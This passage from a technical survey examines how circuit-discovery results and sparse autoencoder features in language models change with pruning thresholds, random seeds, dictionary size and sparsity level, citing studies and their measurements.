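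The composition of Mahale's grid affects the result because the rule for selecting circuits discarded 52.3% of specifications, and did so unevenly. It kept 99.7% of those using comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, but only 22% of those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Specifications using comprehensiveness therefore make up 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%. Many of the surviving circuits have never passed a test of whether they can do the task alone, and their answers agree with one another barely more than chance predicts.

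The study is also a single-author preprint about one model and one task. Its narrow confidence intervals cover only uncertainty within this grid, not other networks. Mahale pre-registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the August version appeared. The exact flip rate could easily change. The more durable finding is that switching between widely used options in one software library is enough to reverse a conclusion about where a network performs a well-studied task.

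### A threshold that changes the winner

The threshold has a modest effect in Mahale's table, but it alone can determine the result of a comparison. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) asked whether a network's circuits become smaller after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens of text, once normally and once with adversarial changes to the token embeddings. Both versions then solved over 99% of IOI prompts.

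Elimadi ranked the edges of each network with EAP-IG and counted how many it took to reach a given faithfulness. This compares two networks rather than two runs on one network, but in either comparison the researcher is free to choose the faithfulness target.

| Faithfulness target | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
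| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The same two rankings of edges lead to different conclusions at different thresholds. At 70%, standard training gives the smaller circuit. At 85%, the level that Hanna and colleagues use, the two circuits look the same size. At 95%, the adversarially trained network needs an eighth as many edges as the standard one.

The advantage at high targets is well supported, since it appeared for all six adversarially trained versions and for another pair of networks trained on a different text collection. The evidence for the reversal at 70% is weaker. Elimadi tested only certain edge counts, each about double the last, so the true gap between the reported counts of 512 and 1,000 could be small. The gap also went the other way in the second pair of networks. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as a partial subgraph, not a circuit.

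Reporting the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size would avoid most of this problem. Reporting a single summary, such as the area under the curve, would not, because that area favours standard training (0.87 against 0.60) and doesn't show the large difference at the top.

### Keeping the edges that survive many thresholds

An analyst can apply several thresholds instead of one and see which edges remain. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, networks that resemble SAEs but learn to imitate the MLP blocks instead of reconstructing activations.

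CIRCUS computes the graph once and prunes it under $B$ different configurations. Each edge $e$ gets a stability score

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[e \in E^{(b)}]$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that configuration $b$ keeps. The score is simply the fraction of configurations that include the edge. Edges with a score of 1 form the core, those from 0.5 up to 1 are contingent, and the rest count as noise.

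If the configurations differ only in how strict a single threshold is, each circuit lies inside the less strict ones, and the core is just the smallest circuit. Parekh avoids this by varying separate thresholds for nodes and edges in opposite directions, so that one configuration keeps few nodes but many of their edges and another does the reverse.

Across nine configurations of pruning thresholds, the circuits had a mean pairwise Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, so changing the thresholds alone changes most of the edges. The core was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits but retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

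Edge weight is a property of the attribution graph, so Parekh also tested the core by intervention. On 20 prompts, copying the core's activations from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 units on average. Copying the same number of random nodes shifted it by 6.8, and copying nodes matched for influence shifted it by 1.6. Copying all the nodes in the union shifted it by 34.2, so the core accounts for much of the effect, but a substantial part depends on nodes outside it.

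Other results suggest that consensus isn't always the best choice. In Gemma, the core retained more weight than equal-sized random samples from the union on only 37 of 50 prompts. The best single configuration for each prompt beat the core on 44, although an analyst wouldn't know in advance which one that would be. The tests cover only short factual prompts in two small models.

The scores describe stability only across the chosen configurations, as Parekh acknowledges. CIRCUS uses the same attribution graph throughout, so it can't detect disagreements caused by the ablation, the estimator or the output metric. Applying the same rule to a broader set of runs may leave very little in the core. No edge appeared in more than 91.5% of the 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues collected, so the core would be empty, while 44 edges would count as contingent.

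Consensus across different ablations can also make an edge look unstable when every run is correct. In the compiled network of Miller and colleagues, the edge that carries position belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when activations are replaced with those from another prompt. With one correct run of each, the edge would score 0.5, and a strict consensus would exclude it.

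## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds

Training an SAE creates its latents, whereas a circuit search selects from heads, MLP blocks and edges that the network already has. A new SAE seed can therefore change the units of an explanation as well as how they fit together. In this section, the seed determines only an SAE's starting weights.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose found the 42% overlap in Pythia-160M by comparing two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on 8 billion tokens at the sixth MLP block. By the same rule, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents in Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger.

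Many of the other latents overlapped somewhat with their counterparts, but far too little to count as the same direction. Where the encoder and decoder matchings gave a Pythia latent two different counterparts, the average similarity was 0.33. For comparison, the best match among 32,768 random directions in a space of that size would have a cosine of about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, with some appearing in nearly every run and many in almost none. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as more runs were added. A curve that levels off above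 zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, although nine runs are too few to say where it would level off.

Many of the latents found in only one SAE have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent. They scored each explanation by how well it separated 100 passages that activate the latent from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a substantial fraction of those found in only one also scored well.

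One latent with no match in the second SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The latent it was paired with had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to stray characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it shows that a single run can miss a meaningful latent, but not how often this happens.

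### Reports of much higher agreement

According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies had found more agreement across seeds, with more than 90% of latents recurring in smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2 with the L1 penalty. One study they cite, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), used SAEs that weren't especially small. They started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 stayed alive. The study also used a more lenient measure, which looked for the most similar decoder direction in the other SAE and didn't compare encoders.

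The L1 penalty probably helps make features more stable across seeds, because Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with it than with TopK. But it doesn't guarantee stability. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) report that only 1–2% of matched latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in small L1-trained SAEs for networks that solve physics equations.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Among the seven SAE designs they compared on Pythia-160M, TopK had the highest PW-MCC and the standard L1 design had the lowest, at 0.47. The L1 SAEs' many dead latents explain at least part of this difference. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so every dead latent with an arbitrary direction lowers the score.

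For TopK autoencoders, the mean matched cosine similarity was 0.82 with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and 0.79 with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The headline figure of 0.80 approximates both results.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report both the average similarity between runs and the fraction of latents shared across them for the same TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The average best decoder cosine between runs was 0.79, but only 64% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other two runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that the average latent had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs.

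| Study | Site and number of latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP, 32,768 | Encoder and decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP, 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, 65,536 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.79 |
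| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, 8,192 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream, 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in an average other run | 75% |

A mean cosine near 0.8 can therefore occur with a share of 64% when the measure ignores the encoder. Requiring the encoder to match too lowers the share further, but the sites and dictionary sizes also differ, so the table can't show how much each contributes.

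All of these numbers may somewhat overstate how well latents match across seeds, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each fed every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the runs easier to match, and that latents might agree less if the order changed too.

### Estimating the stability of each latent

With two runs, one can sort latents into matched and unmatched, but can't distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that always recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate each latent's probability of recurring. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 64 latents active per token.

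Take one SAE as the anchor, and let $e_i$ be the decoder direction of its latent $i$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ that of latent $j$ in run $k$. The estimated probability that latent $i$ reappears is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right\}$$

It is the fraction of the other $N = 95$ runs that contain a close match, with a standard error of at most about 0.05. Matching is by nearest neighbour, but one-to-one matching gave nearly identical results.

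Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than 4 of the 95 runs) and stable if it is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more). Their published tables give two sets of figures for this setting, with 8.0% or 9.8% of latents unstable and 44.7% or 52.2% stable. Most of the remaining latents are closer to the stable end. The unstable share is well below the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine SAEs, as expected from a matching rule that leaves out the encoder.

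The share of unstable latents varies with the model and the layer. At the same dictionary size, 21.9% of latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 small and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. The trend was less clear in Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap in early layers, but they also found less in the last layer, with little change in between.

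A control experiment suggests that the measure reflects something the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, and most latents became unstable. Automatic explanations could still score highly on the untrained network, so a good explanation of a latent that appears in only one run is weaker evidence than it seems that the latent reflects something learned.

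### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting the activations of some latents to zero and measuring the damage. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

Even so, removing stable latents did much more damage than removing unstable ones. It caused a larger drop in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. It also caused a larger rise in GPT-2's next-token prediction loss when the researchers put the resulting reconstruction back into the model. Removing even a large number of unstable latents raised this loss only modestly.

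These averages over ordinary text reveal little about a latent that matters only in one unusual context. For example, a latent that detects a rare kind of dangerous request could have almost no effect on the average loss, even if it is the one an analyst is looking for. Four-for-one removal corrects for how often the latents are active, but not for how much they matter when active.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries of the usual size from the pool. After brief further training, a dictionary of the most reproducible latents explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of the least reproducible latents did worse than an SAE given the same brief training from random weights.

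The pooled dictionary's automatic explanations scored 0.850 on average, against 0.818 for an ordinary SAE, but the dictionary did slightly worse on two tests of how precisely latents isolate a concept. The further training moved some of the chosen latents towards directions that recur less often, so those directions must be of some use for reconstruction. Pooling also requires the analyst to train several full SAEs to obtain one.

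### What unstable latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe both stable and unstable latents. Unstable latents mostly got descriptions of spelling: words that start with "wr", names that start with "Mc", capital letters or punctuation. Stable latents more often got descriptions of meaning or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns, or "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

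Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 latents.

Some unstable latents probably do respond to a particular string of letters, but others may only appear to, because an explainer could fall back on spelling when a latent's examples have nothing deeper in common. One published explanation describes words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". Another describes partial words with double letters, yet its examples include "Phys" and "feat", which have none. A latent that combined parts of several unrelated features might well produce examples like these.

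### Why seeds disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss, whose many local optima let different starting weights lead to different dictionaries. They also suspect that shared starting weights partly explain why another group could match latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public SAE collection. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

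Non-convexity explains how runs can differ, but not why some latents recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Part of the reason is that some features are rare. A latent lowers the loss only on tokens where it is active, so one active on a few tokens in a million hardly changes the average loss. If a dictionary has room for only some of the rare features, many of them would lower the loss by nearly the same amount. The starting weights can then determine which ones get a latent, much as small score changes determine which borderline edges enter a circuit.

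Song and colleagues found the pattern this account predicts. They sorted pairs of matched latents from two TopK SAEs by how often the latents are active, using the lower rate in each pair.

| Active tokens per million | Matched pairs | Mean decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

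The trend is steady, but frequency leaves much of the variation in matching unexplained. The cosines in the second row have a standard deviation of 0.30, so many rare latents match closely and many others hardly match at all. Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of unmatched latents that are active more often than the latents all nine SAEs share.

The remaining explanation is that two runs may find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. Suppose the first SAE has three latents whose directions are perpendicular, so that they can serve as coordinate axes: $a_1 = (1,0,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $a_3 = (0,0,1)$. One of them, $a_1$, stands for a repeated name. The second SAE has three different latents in their place:

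$$b_1 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad b_2 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad b_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

These also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so they span exactly the same three-dimensional space. The cosines between the two sets are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
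| $a_1$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| $a_2$ | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| $a_3$ | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

No cosine reaches 0.7, so the shared fraction is zero. PW-MCC is 0.67 because the best one-to-one matching pairs every latent with a partner at that cosine. A measure that compares the whole spaces would give perfect agreement. An analyst looking for the repeated name in the second SAE would find it spread over all three latents, since $a_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}b_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}b_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}b_3$.

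The two dictionaries are not always equally good. If $a_1$ is active alone at strength 1, the first SAE needs a single latent. To reconstruct it exactly, the second would need a negative amount of $b_3$, which a ReLU latent can't produce. Its best approximation activates $b_1$ and $b_2$ at strength 2/3 each, which uses two latents and leaves a ninth of the squared length unexplained. A loss that rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction will therefore be lower for the first dictionary if the activations line up with its axes.

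Training could still end with the second dictionary in two situations. The activations may be spread evenly in all directions within the space, so no set of axes is better than any other and more data wouldn't help. Or the first dictionary's axes may be better but active so rarely that their advantage barely changes the average loss. The second case links this explanation to the one about rare features.

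### Evidence for shared subspaces

To test whether this happens in real SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions of all the unstable latents in one run. They then found the $r$ directions that best summarise this set. Let $P_a(r)$ be the projection onto those $r$ directions for run $a$, and $X_s$ the matrix of unstable decoder directions in another run $s$. The overlap is

$$\frac{\|P_a(r)\, X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

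This is the share of the squared length of the second run's directions that lies within the space from the first run. In the three-latent example, it equals 1 when $r = 3$. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a space from one run captured another run's unstable latents nearly as well as the other run's own best space of the same size.

In GPT-2 small, the unstable latents occupy a smaller subspace than the stable ones, but it still takes up well over half of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Effective rank, the measure of dimension used here, counts how many directions a set would need if it used them all equally. It was 59–65% of 768, or roughly 450 to 500, for the unstable latents, and about 620 for equally large samples of stable latents.

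Some overlap would arise by chance, since a random 480-dimensional subspace of 768 dimensions captures 62.5% of a vector's squared length on average. A more informative baseline would be how well the space of the *stable* latents captures the unstable ones. If it captured them almost as well, the overlap would mostly reflect directions that all of the SAE's latents tend to use.

A second test gives better evidence that unstable latents occupy a distinct region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. It performed about as well on the new SAE as on the one it was trained on, with F1 scores of around 0.67 to 0.73. F1 combines the share of unstable latents that the classifier finds with the share of latents it labels unstable that actually are. If a tenth of the latents were unstable,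 labelling every latent unstable would give an F1 of only 0.18.

The region that unstable latents occupy is therefore fairly reproducible, even though their individual directions are not. About 1,300 to 1,600 unstable latents share a region of 450 to 500 effective dimensions, or about three times as many directions as dimensions. This allows many more arrangements than rotating three perpendicular axes does. Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which the same thing happens by design, but they note that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. Some may be rare features that one run happened to pick up and the others missed.

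If one run missed a rare feature, training more SAEs and pooling their latents may recover it. Pooling doesn't help if the runs have divided one region along different axes, because each new run adds directions without showing which are right. In that case, a claim about the whole region, such as the effect of removing all of it at once, may hold up better than a claim about any one latent in it.

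### Predicting stability from a single run

Training several SAEs just to learn which latents to trust takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether properties of a single SAE could predict which of its latents would recur. They trained three TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 latents and 64 active per token. They labelled a latent stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. They excluded latents that matched in only one, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for the whole dictionary.

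Their classifier used six quantities:

| Quantity | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding (mean cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same SAE) | 0.816 |
| Contribution to reconstruction when active | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Crowding is narrowly the best single predictor, but removing it lowers the combined score by 0.032, while removing mean activation lowers it by 0.037.

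The weak result for frequency seems to conflict with the clear trend that Song and colleagues found, probably because Lim and colleagues excluded every latent that was active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the lowest cosines were among latents with fewer than 54 activations per million. The exclusion was sensible because it stopped the classifier from scoring well just by spotting dead latents, but it also removed the range where frequency matters most.

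Latents with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many latents, and that isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

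In a crowded region, a latent might pass the 0.7 threshold just because another latent happened to lie nearby in the other SAE. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents were active. Across the evaluation text, the activations of a stable latent and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, where an accidental match should have been easiest.

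Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that a match is not just an arbitrary member of a shared subspace. The argument is convincing for stable latents, but it doesn't apply to the unstable ones, which have no match to compare and are the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues meant to explain. The crowding result also doesn't rule out rotation among the unstable latents. The three perpendicular latents in the example are as isolated from one another as three directions can be, and a second run could still replace all of them.

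The classifier also works on SAEs it wasn't trained on. It scored 0.848 on SAEs for Pythia-160M, against 0.852 for a classifier fitted to those SAEs directly. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772 against 0.823, but only after the researchers rescaled the six quantities to suit the new model. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than chance, because one of the quantities varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. It transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one.

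An analyst could therefore train several SAEs once, on a small model, and use the classifier to choose which latents to study first in a larger one. The classifier isn't accurate enough to establish that any single latent is stable. Even at an AUC of 0.869, it ranks the unstable latent higher in about one of every eight stable–unstable pairs. A researcher whose argument depends on a particular latent would still need to train a second SAE and look for that latent there.

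## Features across dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training methods

Unlike a new seed, a new dictionary size or sparsity level changes the optimization problem an SAE is trained to solve, so some disagreement between SAEs with different settings is expected. This disagreement matters most to analysts who hope that one SAE will list the features the model actually uses.

### Feature splitting

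When a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*. One SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, which responded to the letters, the digits and the encoded ASCII characters in base64 text.

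Splitting does little harm to interpretation, since "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be accurate descriptions, but it lowers measured agreement. A one-to-one matching can pair the broad latent with only one of the three narrow ones, and even that pair may have a cosine similarity below 0.7.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption*. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" (F1 score 0.81). The latent stayed off for the word "short", although the model can spell it.

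Another latent, which responds to "short" in any capitalisation, encoded the first letter instead. The researchers had used a linear classifier to find a "starts with S" direction, and this latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to it as the main latent's is. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it damaged the model's first-letter answer far more than ablating any other latent. The ablation had no significant effect if the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction beforehand.

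This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" contains one unit of each. With a separate latent for each direction, two latents are active at strength 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. With a single latent that points halfway between the two directions, the strength is 1.41 and so is the penalty. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly.

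Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. The broad latent kept exactly the right decoder direction, but its encoder no longer activated it in the cases that the narrow latent covered. A measure that compares only decoders, such as PW-MCC, would therefore score two SAEs as agreeing on "starts with S" even if the latent activates on "short" in only one of them.

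In language models, absorption occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones. Tuning size and sparsity can reduce it but doesn't remove it.

### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size yields canonical units, their term for a set of units that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

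To test completeness, the paper introduces SAE stitching, which adds one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is called novel because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is called a reconstruction latent. The smaller SAE already represents that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

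Decoder similarity served as a shortcut because testing every combination of latents would take too long. In GPT-2 small, latents whose best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and latents with closer matches tended to increase it. For the Gemma SAEs, the threshold was 0.4. A cut-off of 0.7 that separates new from old information well in one model can therefore work badly in another.

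The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 (43%) that were novel relative to the SAE with 768. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was missing information rather than just representing it more coarsely.

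With the same cut-off, 94% of latents had a match when the two SAEs were the same size. This is one of the results behind the "more than 90%" that Paulo and Belrose cite for earlier work on GPT-2. The measure is lenient, but both comparisons use it, so for these SAEs doubling a small dictionary changed the latents much more than retraining at the same size did.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

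To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The other four options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

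The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found leave nearly half of the variation among these latents unexplained. A meta-SAE with a different size or sparsity level could also find different parts. The experiment is good evidence that latents in a large SAE are often combinations, but it doesn't establish that the parts are the model's basic units, and Leask and colleagues don't claim that it does. They doubt that any single SAE size gives a canonical set of latents, and they advise choosing the size that works best for the task.

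### When the sparsity level is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a badly chosen L0, the average number of active latents per token, gives wrong features. They therefore consider it a mistake to treat the sparsity level as a similar matter of taste, as analysts usually do when they plot reconstruction error against L0 and pick a point on the curve.

Their simplest test uses artificial activations built from five perpendicular features, two of which are active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. The SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, so L0 can be fractional. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five features. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from that dictionary during training, and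 the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, those latents took on a negative amount of it.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. Every latent was affected at an L0 of 5, but many were still correct at 18. Setting L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high, although most practitioners worry about the latter.

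An SAE with too few active latents can't include every feature that is present, so it reduces its error by having each latent also write a little of the features that usually accompany its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. An analyst relying on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local optimum of the loss. The loss favors the same kind of error whatever the seed, so comparing seeds would not expose it.

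Real language models come with no list of true features to check against, so the researchers propose an indirect measure. For an SAE with $h$ decoder directions $d_i$, they compute

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

which is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents in the same SAE. If many latents contain bits of the same common features, they point in more similar directions and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0.

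In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing (predicting a labelled concept from a few latents) also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The evidence against very low L0 values is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200. For one Gemma layer, the measure is nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that no single level suits them all. In the first-letter study, the cleanest latents for Gemma-2-2B came from SAEs with lower L0 values, 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though Chanin and colleagues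 warn against inferring an optimum from averages that vary so much by letter.

A "true L0" exists only if there is a definite list of features, which the artificial data have by construction. If a model's features come at several levels of detail, as the stitching results suggest, the number active on a token depends on the level, so the right L0 depends on the dictionary size.

### Settings that change agreement between seeds

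Settings also affect how much two SAEs agree when only their starting weights differ. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when they increased the number of latents or $k$, and more when they trained for longer. They also found more overlap for L1-trained SAEs than for TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, but this is the least certain of these patterns because Song and colleagues found the reverse.

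These trends are evidence against absorption as the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Absorption becomes more common with longer training and less common with larger $k$. If it were the main cause, longer training should reduce agreement and larger $k$ should increase it, but the opposite happened. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, though the usual test was designed for the residual stream and may miss absorption in MLPs.

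Lim and colleagues measured the effects of $k$ and training length together. In addition to their Pythia-70M SAEs with $k = 64$, they also trained SAEs with $k = 128$ and $k = 256$, using three seeds for each, and compared them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. The table shows the results at 1 billion tokens. A latent again counts as stable if it has a match in both other runs.

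| $k$ | Latents active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

For the two smaller values of $k$, stability rose along an S-shaped curve during training, but for $k = 256$ it stayed near zero throughout. This is partly because 69.3% of the latents at $k = 256$ were dead, meaning they never activated. Even among the live latents, only about 16% were stable. Stability at $k = 256$ remained lower even with the similarity threshold lowered to suit each value of $k$.

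All the runs used the same learning rate, so the SAEs with $k = 256$ may simply have trained badly. The sparsity limit may also have barely constrained them, since an SAE that can use 256 directions at once has many ways to reconstruct 512-dimensional activations well. The optimum of about 200 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work is consistent with this. Their models have residual streams of 2,048 and 2,304 dimensions, so 200 is about 9–10% of the width, while 64 is 12.5% of the width in Pythia-70M.

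### Good scores on less data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual quality scores don't show whether an SAE has trained enough for its latents to be reproducible. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

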